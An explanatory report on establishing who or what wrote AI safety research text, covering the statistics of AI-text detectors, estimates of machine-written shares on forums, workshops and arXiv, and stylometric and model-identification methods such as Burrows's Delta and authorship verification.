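# Establishing the provenance of AI safety research text

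## What would it mean to know where a research text came from?

Knowing the provenance of a research text means knowing who or what chose its words, who or what did the research behind it, and who vouches for it. For most of the history of science, a reader could learn all of this from the author list. That list is no longer a reliable guide because of language models, which are programs that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from learned probabilities. A model can now draft a paper, and an agent built on a model can run the experiments that the paper reports. AI safety researchers use both, so these systems now produce some of the literature about themselves.

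AI safety research is technical work on making AI trustworthy rather than merely more powerful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the work into four areas: assessing risks, developing reliable and secure systems, controlling those systems once they are in use, and preparing society for the failures that still occur. Its glossary defines alignment as creating or modifying an AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes alignment as an open scientific problem. Some researchers work on it by examining a model's internal components for signs of trouble, and others by using AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

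AI safety papers appear on arXiv, a server where authors post preprints without waiting for peer review, and at machine-learning conferences such as ICML and ICLR and their workshops. AI companies also publish reports and run research pages, such as Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Much of the debate takes place on three web forums: LessWrong, the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement) and the Alignment Forum, a more selective site that shares its software and database with LessWrong. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected the field's literature, including 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 Alignment Forum posts. Those counts are four years old, and posts are usually shorter than papers. The Alignment Forum's founders preferred a forum to a journal because it offered immediate publication and distributed rating of quality, according to the site's FAQ,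 *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* In 2021, only 50 to 100 members could post there without review. LessWrong is open to far more people, many of whom write under pseudonyms. Safety research therefore ranges from refereed papers with ten named authors to posts by people known only by a username.

### Four questions in one

Someone who asks "who wrote this?" may want to know who or what chose the words, which model it was if a model chose them, who or what did the research, or who will answer for the claims if they turn out to be wrong. Forensic linguists, who analyse language as evidence, already keep several such questions apart. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, separates the tasks of deciding whether a text is AI-generated, identifying which model produced it and judging how large a part the model played, each with its own methods and ways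 of failing.

The answers can differ widely for a single paper. For example, a researcher might suspect that a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests refuses less often when the request is in the middle of a long spreadsheet. She describes the idea in half a page to an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a code editor. The agent writes the test prompts, runs them against three chatbots, discards one batch of results as faulty and tabulates the rest. A model from a different company drafts the paper from the agent's logs. She rewrites the introduction, cuts a section, softens the abstract and posts the paper under her name alone.

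The drafting model chose most of the words, but not those in the introduction. A different model ran the experiments, so a test of the prose could at best identify the one that drafted it. The researcher conceived the project and the agent carried it out. She alone vouches for the work, including the decision to throw out a batch of data that she may never have looked at. Now suppose that a colleague has the agent come up with an idea and do the research, then writes the whole paper himself. A perfect detector of machine prose would flag her paper but not his, even though a machine did almost all of his research.

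Both cases are plausible. In April 2026 Anthropic described agents that it had left to work on an alignment problem, where they proposed their own ideas, ran experiments, analysed the results and shared code with one another. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) sorted the AI-use statements of 159 papers by the largest AI contribution each described. In 61 papers, AI helped with the text or with chores such as literature search and formatting. In 37, it provided input such as ideas, analysis or help with a proof, which the authors then acted on. In 24, it did research work largely on its own. The remaining 37 concerned code. Many of the statements are too vague to show much about what the AI did. For example, an author who discloses "data generation" doesn't specify which data the AI generated or for what purpose.

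In *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on the mathematics of AI-text detection, Schnell (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro connected his question to statistical decision theory, proposed early structures and generated portions of early drafts. He chose the problem, corrected the mathematics, rewrote most sections and took full responsibility. A reader could not recover that history from the finished prose, and a count of machine-written words would not measure what the model contributed. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which is about AI-assisted work in information theory, points out that a short lemma from a model may resolve the main obstacle to a theorem, and that the lemma remains an AI contribution after humans have checked it.

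On vouching there is a common working rule. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to research done with AI, holds authors responsible for claims, citations and experiments whichever tools produced them. (Whether a person's word adds anything to a claim that readers can check for themselves is a philosophical dispute.)

A venue that regulates AI use has to pick one of these questions, and may pick one as a proxy for another. The position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, permits AI in the research but requires that humans substantially write the paper. The imagined researcher breaks that rule, while her colleague does not, at least as far as the prose is concerned. Yet part of the chairs' reasoning concerns vouching. Reviewers faced with recognisably machine-written text cannot know whether the authors verified every line, so the rule uses human writing as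 a proxy for that care.

### What a flag is worth

A detector is software that estimates from a text alone whether a language model wrote it. Its true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. The likelihood ratio of a flag is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. It measures how many times more probable the flag is if a machine wrote the text than if a human did. Courts also receive some forensic evidence as likelihood ratios.

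None of these is the number that a reader wants, which is the probability that a particular paper is machine-written now that the detector has flagged it. For that one also needs the base rate, the share of machine-written papers in the pile that the paper came from. Bayes' theorem connects them, most simply in odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

A detector that catches 90% of machine-written text and wrongly flags 1% of human text has a likelihood ratio of 90. If 2% of 10,000 papers are machine-written, it flags 180 of the 200 machine-written papers and 98 of the 9,800 human ones. Despite this high ratio, a flagged paper has only about a 65% chance (180 out of 278) of being machine-written.

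Now suppose that the false positive rate is 0.1% and that machines wrote 20% of the papers. The detector flags 1,800 of the 2,000 machine-written papers and 8 of the 8,000 human-written ones, so the probability that a flagged paper is machine-written rises to about 99.6%. Both the false positive rate and the share of machine-written papers differ from the previous case, and it helps to change them one at a time.

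| False positive rate | Machine-written share | Machine-written papers flagged, of 10,000 | Human papers flagged, of 10,000 | Probability that a flagged paper is machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 180 | about 10 | 95% |
| 1% | 20% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 1,800 | 8 | 99.6% |

A tenfold better detector and a tenfold larger share of machine text raise the probability that a flagged text is machine-written by roughly the same amount. In Schnell's example, a detector correctly classifies 95% of machine-written essays and 95% of human ones. An essay it flags has a 16% chance of being machine-written if 1 essay in 100 is, and a 95% chance if half are.

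It is hard for a reviewer to know which base rate to use. The share of machine-written text across arXiv may differ from the share at one workshop or among one group of authors, and each would give a different probability that a flagged text is machine-written. The false positive rate can also vary with the kind of text, so a rate measured on news articles may not hold for proofs. Whatever the rates, a flag can't give certainty. As Schnell notes, it could prove machine authorship only if no human could have written the text, which is an implausible assumption for ordinary prose.

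Pangram, the commercial detector that the NeurIPS chairs used, splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and scores each one. The paper's overall score is the percentage of windows that cross a threshold, which is different from the probability in the table. As NeurIPS explained, a score of 100% means that every window crossed the threshold, which can happen even if a machine didn't write every word.

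Even a perfect detector would show only whether AI wrote the text, not whether it supplied the ideas. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, considers a conference that wants to reject authors who let AI do their thinking. In her example, 40% of authors have their own ideas and do much of their own writing, 40% leave most of both to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. A near-perfect detector flags the last two groups, so the probability that a flagged author also left the thinking to AI is 40 out of 60, or two-thirds. If the conference counts rejecting an acceptable paper as twice as bad as accepting an unacceptable one, then at two-thirds it does equally well by rejecting or accepting flagged papers. If the third group grew to 25% and the first shrank to 35%, the probability would fall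 to 0.62, and accepting them would be the better choice. Jessica notes that the percentages are made up. But a more accurate detector would not change the two-thirds, because that figure depends on how authors use AI.

### Measuring a trend and judging a paper

The weaker detector in the table would falsely accuse 98 authors when machines write 2% of the papers. It is nonetheless a perfectly good instrument for finding out that the share is 2%. It flags 278 papers in 10,000, or 2.78%, and anyone who knows its error rates can correct for them:

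share = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate) = (2.78% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 2%

The analyst needs to know only how many false flags to expect, not which flags are false, though the 98 are still wrongly flagged. If the error rates stay the same from year to year, they also cannot create a trend, because any lasting rise in flags has to come from a rise in machine text.

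Interpreting a detector's results therefore requires knowing its error rates, and old text offers a way to measure the false positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran two detectors over 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. These pages predate capable language models, so every flag was a false positive. The NeurIPS chairs ran a similar but smaller test on 159 papers from a 2022 conference that preceded ChatGPT, and none had half or more of its windows flagged. This result is somewhat reassuring, but a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of papers would still flag none of the 159 about one time in five.

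One can also estimate what share of a collection is machine-written without classifying any single document. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) did this for peer reviews. The researchers took human-written reviews, had a model generate a matching set from the same reviewing instructions, and used the two sets to estimate how often humans and the model use each word. They then treated a body of reviews of unknown origin as a mixture in which some fraction α was machine-written, and looked for the α that made the observed words most probable. In a version that works sentence by sentence, the best α maximises the product, over all the sentences, of (1 − α)H + αA, where H and A are the probabilities of a sentence's words under human and machine authorship. The researchers also tested the method on artificial mixtures whose true proportions they knew.

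Any fault in the reference texts carries over into such an estimate. If a field's writers have always favored words that are common in model output, their work will look machine-written beside a general sample of human prose. To examine that risk, *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) estimates the share for each country and field twice, once against a pooled reference and once against the group's own, and includes papers from 2021 as a placebo. The error rates, and with them the estimated trend, will also change if people pick up models' habits from reading so much of their output, or if new models lose those habits.

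Some researchers who measure the share of AI-generated text avoid making claims about individual texts. *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* recounts an exchange between a journalist and Jenna Russell, a University of Maryland doctoral student whose team had used Pangram on published articles. The journalist had found an article that a fresh check labeled 100% AI-generated but the team's own database listed as "mixed". Russell replied that the team accuses no one and that "we report trends at an aggregate level". A disagreement over one article has little effect on an average over thousands, but it can harm the article's writer.

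A venue that must decide on individual papers has reason to look for evidence besides a detector's score. NeurIPS rejected 178 position papers, 77 of them on Pangram's score alone. But for another 123, with scores between 80% and 90%, it gave authors the chance to produce a version history showing what they had written before using AI.

An audit trail is a dated record of drafts, prompts and edits that shows how a text was made. The other evidence is in the words themselves. Detectors rely on style, as does stylometry, the older practice of attributing texts by measuring habits such as how often common words occur. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's operator builds into its word choices as it writes, and that someone with the key can test for later. Only the audit trail can show who did the research as well as who chose the words, but it depends on the honesty of whoever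 kept it. Schnell notes that even a valid cryptographic signature does not by itself establish that the recorded history is true or complete.

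## How much AI safety research text do models already write?

No census of AI safety writing exists, so the share that models write has to be inferred from counts of related text: one workshop's submissions, a sample of LessWrong posts, and larger surveys of arXiv and biomedical journals. These counts range from about 0.1% to 74%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each count treats as machine-written and in whether it covers everything authors submit or only what a venue accepts.

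### A workshop and a forum

The closest measurement comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which ran at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML again in 2026. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks function. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the third edition, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno write that the current lack of understanding of these networks causes significant safety issues. Many safety researchers work on the subject, though not every workshop paper is about safety.

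Submissions to the workshop rose from 143 to 320 to 801 over three editions, and the last increase took only seven months. The program chairs ran the papers through Pangram, using the same version, threshold and scoring method as the NeurIPS chairs. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that Pangram gave a probability above 0.75 of being AI-generated. Heavily flagged papers became more common over the same period. The chairs had already suspected this from reading hundreds of abstracts. They know the subject well, but they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. They hoped to publish some of the high-scoring abstracts as examples, but nearly all the authors they asked refused.

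Single-author papers also rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 (about 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (more than 190), accounting for over a quarter of the workshop's growth. The share of papers from people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Both groups of papers scored higher than average on Pangram. One would expect these changes if models let one person do the writing that used to take a team, but the chairs point out that the field is growing anyway and do not try to separate the two causes.

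Few of the heavily flagged papers did well. Over 90% of the spotlight papers, the workshop's top tier, had less than a quarter of their windows flagged, and scores rose steadily through the lower tiers to the rejected papers. The chairs also rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review. They used one automated screen for abstracts that Pangram scored as heavily AI-generated and another for fabricated references, and a chair then read every paper that either screen flagged. The 59 papers therefore have high scores partly because of how the chairs selected them. This selection doesn't explain the spotlight papers' low scores, but reviewers may have preferred those papers because the research was better or because the prose was easier to follow, and the scores don't show which.

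LessWrong shows a similar divide. Ruby (2026), in *I spent $715 trying to claim the Pangram bounty*, sampled 160 posts from each year, half by new users and half by established ones. Pangram flagged 16% of the new users' submissions in 2024 and 74% in 2026, compared with 3% and 6% of the established users' posts. With only 80 posts per group each year, the rise among established users, from about two flagged posts to five, could easily be chance. The rise among new users, from about 13 to 59, is very unlikely to be.

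Ruby, who helps to run the site, tried to win a bounty by getting Pangram to flag human writing. Ruby picked 1,226 passages from before 2020 that seemed likely to trigger it, and Pangram flagged none of them. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain much of the 74%.

New and established users do not post in equal numbers, so the 40% average of the two groups is not the machine-written share of LessWrong. LessWrong uses Pangram to screen newcomers' first submissions, so many of the flagged posts may never have reached readers. The sample covers posts on all subjects, not just AI safety. There is no comparable count for the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum.

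### arXiv and the journals

On October 31, 2025, arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review and position papers in computer science, saying that models were writing too many of them, but it gave no figures. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used a model to separate reviews (including surveys and position papers) from other papers, then estimated the machine-written share of each group from titles and abstracts.

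Elazar and Antoniak made each estimate twice, once with Pangram and once with the word-frequency method that researchers had earlier applied to peer reviews. Liang and colleagues (2025) had adapted that method to scientific papers, fitting it on papers from 2020 and testing it on mixtures made from 2022 papers. Almost none of the papers from 2020 to 2022 can have been machine-written, but the method put the machine-written share at 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers. Review papers evidently had some of the vocabulary of model output before models wrote them. Elazar and Antoniak adjusted the method's estimates for later papers to account for these errors. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the older papers.

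Among computer science papers from 2025, Pangram flagged 43.3% of review papers and 23.3% of other papers as machine-written, and the corrected word-frequency estimates were 28.2% and 18.9%. So arXiv was right that review papers are more often machine-written. But there are far more papers of other kinds, and Elazar and Antoniak estimate that these include almost six times as many machine-written papers as the reviews do.

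The study has relevant figures by arXiv category and by topic, but neither set isolates AI safety. Safety researchers post in several arXiv categories, and the machine-written share in the sample was 20.2% in Computers and Society, 13.0% in Artificial Intelligence, 9.9% in Machine Learning and 8.8% in Computation and Language. These shares are lower than the 2025 figures because the sample pools several years. The topic labels come from OpenAlex, an online index of scholarship. Under the label "Safety Research", 15.9% of papers were machine-written, but the label also covers work outside AI, so 15.9% is not a figure for AI safety specifically. Reviews made up 59.7% of the papers under that label, the highest share of any topic in the comparison, which suggests that arXiv's rule affects writing about safety unusually strongly.

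A much higher estimate appeared in July 2026. The pseudonymous developer dopamine_daddy (2026) scored the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers with a home-made detector and flagged about 39% of those from January 2026. In computer science the share peaked at 65%, while in mathematics it barely moved from 0.7%. Among papers from before ChatGPT it was about 0.4%. The news site NeuronFeed reports that the detector misses roughly 20% of machine-written papers, because the developer tuned it to avoid false flags. With the correction for error rates from the previous section, 39% flagged would mean that about 48% were machine-written:

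(39% − 0.4%) / (80% − 0.4%) ≈ 48%

The same calculation for computer science gives 81%. Both results assume that the detector misses the same share of machine text in every field, which is doubtful. The developer warns that the detector may fail on papers full of proofs, so the figure for mathematics may be low only because those papers contain little prose to score.

This is weaker evidence than Elazar and Antoniak's study. Hacker News commenters asked whether the detector had been trained on the same old papers used to check it, and one called the explanation of its calibration "borderline uninterpretable". The developer replied that they had tried to prevent this and that a new detector might well have faults.

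Biomedical journals look very different. Richard She (2026), in *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, ran Pangram on the main text of articles from 13 journals, excluding methods sections. Pangram flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of the papers published in 2025, and none in a sample of 1,000 papers from 2021. Only 6 of 5,077 papers appeared to be machine-written throughout, and none of the six disclosed any use of AI, although their journals required disclosure.

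Richard She then checked 18 other papers published that year by those six papers' senior authors, and 16 contained flagged text. As at the workshop, machine prose was concentrated among certain authors. It was rare in the most selective journals, such as *Nature* and *Cell*, where it mostly appeared in closing remarks or in passages on the study's limitations.

### Why the estimates disagree

The detectors and their thresholds differ, but the unit of counting matters at least as much. Suppose a model wrote two of a paper's 20 windows, the abstract and the closing discussion. If Pangram flags both correctly, the paper counts as machine-written in Elazar and Antoniak's main analysis, which looks only at the title and abstract. It also counts towards Richard She's 12.4%, which requires one flagged passage. But it scores only 10% on the workshop's scale, near the human end, so it would probably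 not be among the 28% of position papers that the NeurIPS chairs counted as using AI substantially for the writing.

| Texts | Source | What counts as machine-written | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong submissions by new users, 2026 | Ruby | Pangram flags the post | 74% |
| LessWrong posts by established users, 2026 | Ruby | Pangram flags the post | 6% |
| arXiv papers in ten fields, January 2026 | dopamine_daddy | Home-made detector flags the full text | 39% |
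| arXiv computer science other than reviews, 2025 | Elazar and Antoniak | Pangram flags the title and abstract | 23.3% |
| The same | Elazar and Antoniak | Pangram flags the abstract and also the full text | about 16% |
| Biomedical journal articles, 2025 | Richard She | Pangram flags at least one passage | 12.4% |
| Biomedical journal articles | Richard She | Pangram flags the whole paper | 0.1% |

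The two biomedical figures come from the same detector but differ by a factor of about a hundred. The two arXiv figures from Pangram also differ, because many authors seem to use a model for the abstract but not for the rest. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 computer science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged 57.9% of them. They did not test papers with unflagged abstracts, so neither count would include a paper with a human-written abstract and a machine-written body.

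Some of the gap between 12.4% and 39% also comes from changes in models and habits between 2024 and 2026, because an article that a biomedical journal published in 2025 may have been written a year or more earlier, whereas a preprint goes online within days. Authors' first languages probably make a difference too. Pangram flagged a passage in 32% of the papers from South Korean institutions in Richard She's sample and 26% of those from Chinese ones, but in only 7.4% of those from the United States. He thinks scientists probably use models to write in a second language. If so, two fields with the same attitude to AI could have quite different shares because their authors have different first languages.

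The amount of machine-written text also differs between what authors submit and what readers see. Elazar and Antoniak regard their shares as lower bounds because arXiv did not give them data on the papers its moderators turned away. *Science or Slop?* (2026) used submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR that were also on arXiv, and had to sample deliberately from those with the most AI text, since most of these had been rejected and few were on arXiv. The workshop and LessWrong figures also fit this pattern, in which a moderator or workshop reviewer now sees far more machine-written text than someone who reads only spotlight papers and established posters.

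None of these counts distinguishes papers that a model wrote from papers that it edited. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, notes that readers and reviewers can find it hard to recognise a model's involvement, whether it revised or translated human writing or generated most of the text. DeHaan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Editors, Not Authors*, looked for breaks in style within arXiv papers, which should appear where a model has written one section and a human the next. They concluded that models were mainly editing. Their paper dates from May 2025, before agents that could run experiments and write them up were in common use.

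The upward trend is better established than any of the levels, but it could be an artefact of how a detector was trained. *The rising tide pt1* (2026) describes a detector trained on old arXiv papers labelled as human. Such a detector might recognise those papers and guess about all others, so its results would show a surge in AI text that never happened. The essay finds that this explanation does not fit the observed trend. Ruby's figures are also hard to explain this way, because new and established users were posting in the same year and Pangram flagged one group twelve times as often as the other.

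### Growth in submissions

Some people use the number of papers as a sign of machine writing. According to arXiv's October 2026 announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. On October 1, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions still rose in October, to 42,152.

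Such counts are easy to misread. In *Looks Like it is Happening…* (2026), the physicist Peter Woit noticed that arXiv listed 1,192 papers in high-energy theory for December 2025, against 780 a year earlier, and wondered whether AI was responsible. Chang (2026), in *AI analysis on AI impact on hep-th publications*, had an AI agent confirm the numbers, then found that the search counted papers by the date of their latest revision. Jerry Ling told Woit that the jump disappears when papers are counted by original submission date. Recent papers are the most likely to have been revised recently, so the latest months always appear to have more papers.

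Even a real rise in submissions doesn't measure a rise in machine prose. If an author asks a model to polish a paper they would have written anyway, the flagged share goes up but the number of papers does not. Using an agent to run the experiments for a paper that the author then writes by hand can add to the number of papers without raising the flagged share.

### AI's share of the research

AI companies have published estimates of how much research their models do. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November 2026, OpenAI looked at research tasks that staff had given its agents and that would take a person two to four hours. It estimated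 that the agents had completed 46% of these tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

The two figures are evidence that models already do a good deal of the work at companies that publish safety research, but neither measures how much of the published text a model wrote. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate, so it would stay the same if staff gave the agents twice as many tasks of the same difficulty. Anthropic's 26% is a share of work, but much of a company's research and development consists of code, training runs and failed experiments that never appear in a paper. A model could lead all of that work without writing anything for publication.

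## Can writing style identify an author or a model?

Writing style can identify a person fairly reliably when there are few candidates, the samples from each are long, and the text has had little editing. It can often show which company's model wrote a passage, though rarely which version. Both tasks are harder with a co-authored research paper.

Stylometry relies mainly on function words, such as "of", "but", "while" and "upon". An alignment researcher writes "reward" or "deception" because of her topic, but she uses function words at much the same rate whatever the topic is. Laramée (2018), in a tutorial on stylometry, explains that people use these words largely unconsciously, which also makes them hard for a forger to copy. Mikros describes a theory that such habits differ because people store language in memory as ready-made chunks, from word endings to whole phrases, and no two people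 have heard and read the same things. A person's stock of chunks also changes over a lifetime, so the habits are steady but can change.

### The *Federalist* papers

Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the 85 essays of the *Federalist* in 1787 and 1788 to argue for the new US Constitution, and signed them all "Publius". Shortly before his death in 1804, Hamilton left a note claiming 63 of them. Madison later claimed 12 of those, and who wrote them remained in dispute for about 150 years.

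The statistician Frederick Mosteller could not tell Hamilton from Madison by average sentence length, which was 34.55 words for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. He told The Harvard Crimson in 1962 that words like "war" and "executive" didn't help either, because their frequency depends on the subject. He and David Wallace used function words instead. They had a computer for the statistics but no electronic text, so they cut a printed copy into single words and counted those, according to John D. Cook's *Analyzing the Federalist Papers* (2025). Hamilton used "upon" about three times per 1,000 words, which was 18 times Madison's rate, according to Time magazine.

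A simplified calculation shows how strongly one word can point to an author. In 2,000-word essays, Hamilton would use "upon" six times per essay on average, and Madison would use it once every three essays. If each use were independent of the others, about 0.25% of Hamilton's essays and 72% of Madison's would lack the word. An essay without "upon" would then be nearly 290 times more probable if Madison wrote it than if Hamilton did. This is a likelihood ratio, like the one for a detector's flag. The true ratio is lower because writers tend to repeat a word once they have used it.

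Mosteller and Wallace used Bayes' theorem to combine the evidence from 30 words, and concluded in 1964 that Madison wrote all 12 disputed Federalist essays. Even for No. 55, their weakest case, they put the odds at 100 to 1 in his favour.

Those odds of 100 to 1 assume that one man or the other wrote each essay alone, so they don't apply to an essay the two wrote together. Rudman (2012) argues that many of the 12, if not all, were collaborations. He also objects to the samples of Madison's prose, because some came from outside the *Federalist*, with a 20-year gap in their dates, and a few were not by Madison. Most scholars still credit Madison.

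### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 John Burrows published a simpler method, Delta, which can compare a disputed text with any number of candidates. It starts from the most frequent words in a reference corpus, a collection of comparable texts by many writers. Burrows originally took the top 150, according to *More than Word Frequencies* (2012), and *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives 50 to 500 as the usual range today. The analyst works out how often each word occurs in each text, then converts that rate to a standard score:

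standard score = (rate in the text − mean rate in the corpus) / standard deviation in the corpus

The standard deviation measures how much the rate normally varies from text to text. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the disputed text's standard scores and a candidate's. The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author.

Here is an invented example with three words and two candidates. Rates are per 1,000 words, with standard scores in brackets.

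| Word | Corpus mean | Standard deviation | Author A | Author B | Disputed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 64 (+0.5) | 52 (−1.0) | 56 (−0.5) |
| but | 4 | 1 | 5.5 (+1.5) | 3 (−1.0) | 5 (+1.0) |
| which | 3 | 1 | 2 (−1.0) | 4 (+1.0) | 2.5 (−0.5) |

Delta for A = (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67

Delta for B = (0.5 + 2.0 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.33

So A is the more likely author. Without the standard scores, the answer would have been B, because the raw rates differ from A's by 9 in total and from B's by only 7.5. "The" is so common that differences in its raw rate outweigh those in the other two words.

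### When the author may not be on the list

Some candidate always has the lowest Delta, even if none of them wrote the text. Authorship verification avoids this problem by testing whether one particular person wrote it. *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019) describes a quick way to adapt Delta for verification by adding a sample of people who certainly didn't write the essay and accepting the pupil as its author only if the pupil still has the lowest Delta.

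The impostors method repeatedly tests whether a disputed text is closer in style to the supposed author's writing than to texts by other people, the impostors. In each round, a program picks some of the impostors and some of the style features at random, then ranks the supposed author among those impostors by closeness to the disputed text. If the supposed author ranks near the top in almost every round, the match does not depend on a few words the texts happen to share. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, used a version that favours impostors who write most like the supposed author, with 300 features, 100 impostors and 25 rounds. They then converted the scores to likelihood ratios.

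The choice of impostors strongly affects the result. If an analyst compares a disputed alignment post with writing by one alignment researcher and 100 sports columnists, the researcher will be the closest match even if someone else wrote the post.

Language models can now try to identify an author without a list of candidates. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without providing writing samples or web access. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so the model can't have memorised the answers. It named the author of 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and of none by people it rated as unknown. Pseudonyms gave little protection to prolific writers.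 The model found the username behind 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the same Reddit forum that year.

Fable 5.2 also named a co-author of 46% of 120 new arXiv papers on computation and language. Writing style probably had little to do with this. In a smaller test on 34 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 named an author of 12% from five topic keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. When another model reworded the papers in the larger set, Opus's accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. The same kind of rewording cut its accuracy on a separate set of private peer reviews from about 41% to 15%. So a review's wording seems to reveal its author, but a paper's subject and approach may be enough to identify who wrote it. If an agent continued a well-known researcher's line of work, a model might well name the researcher as the author of the resulting paper.

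### Which model wrote it?

Chat systems write differently enough for a classifier to tell them apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five systems (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per system and tested it on the rest. It identified the right system 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

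Sun and colleagues tested what the classifier relied on by removing different kinds of information from the answers and retraining it each time. When the words of each answer were shuffled, it was still right 88.9% of the time, so much of the evidence lies in word choice, as it did with Hamilton and Madison. With only formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points, it was right 73.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 91.4% on answers that another model had paraphrased, but it had been trained on paraphrases too, so this result doesn't measure how well a classifier trained on ordinary answers would handle a paraphrased text.

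The classifier did less well on closely related models. It distinguished four sizes of the same Qwen model with 59.8% accuracy, against 25% for guessing. It also shared Delta's weakness of only being able to choose from the systems it had trained on. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training and then showed the classifier Grok's answers, it labelled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT's.

Desai and colleagues removed the list here too. They had 34 models from 11 companies write stories, news articles and op-eds, then asked five models to identify the writer of each.

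| Model asked | Right company, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right company, texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Newer models were the hardest to identify. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. It usually attributed these newer texts to an older model from the same company, presumably because its training data included more of that model's writing. This is a problem for checking new research, because researchers are likely to use current models.

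Many of the mistakes involved two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The three best performers attributed at least 89% of these models' texts to Claude. Anthropic has accused both models' makers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. Distillation can pass on the other model's style, as Sun and colleagues had shown on a small scale. After they trained two models on the same ChatGPT conversations, their classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

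A near-perfect score on Claude's texts can therefore be misleading. If Claude wrote 80 of 100 papers and Kimi K3 wrote the other 20, Fable 5.2 would at these rates attribute nearly all 100 to Claude, and almost a fifth of those attributions would be wrong.

### Can a model imitate a named person?

Most attempts to make a model write like a particular person fail. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of someone's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite another person's text in that style. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. Six authorship verification methods rejected most of the results, and the elaborate prompts did no better than the simple one. Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected human texts by the wrong person. One likely reason is that GPT-4o repeated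 words less than people do.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six models that were current in January 2026. They picked 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, showed each model three reviews by one of them, and asked it to review a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if it was close enough to the real reviews to pass a same-author test. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. Grok 4.1 Fast passed 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 2.5%.

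Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, largely by copying. Gupta and Ishihara found about 700 exact sentence matches with the sample reviews under each of their two prompts, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same people. Gemini's success rate was slightly higher with the prompt that told the models not to copy.

These experiments tested people who type a prompt and accept the output. A more determined forger could do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which a more strategic attack fooled verification systems in up to 78% of attempts.

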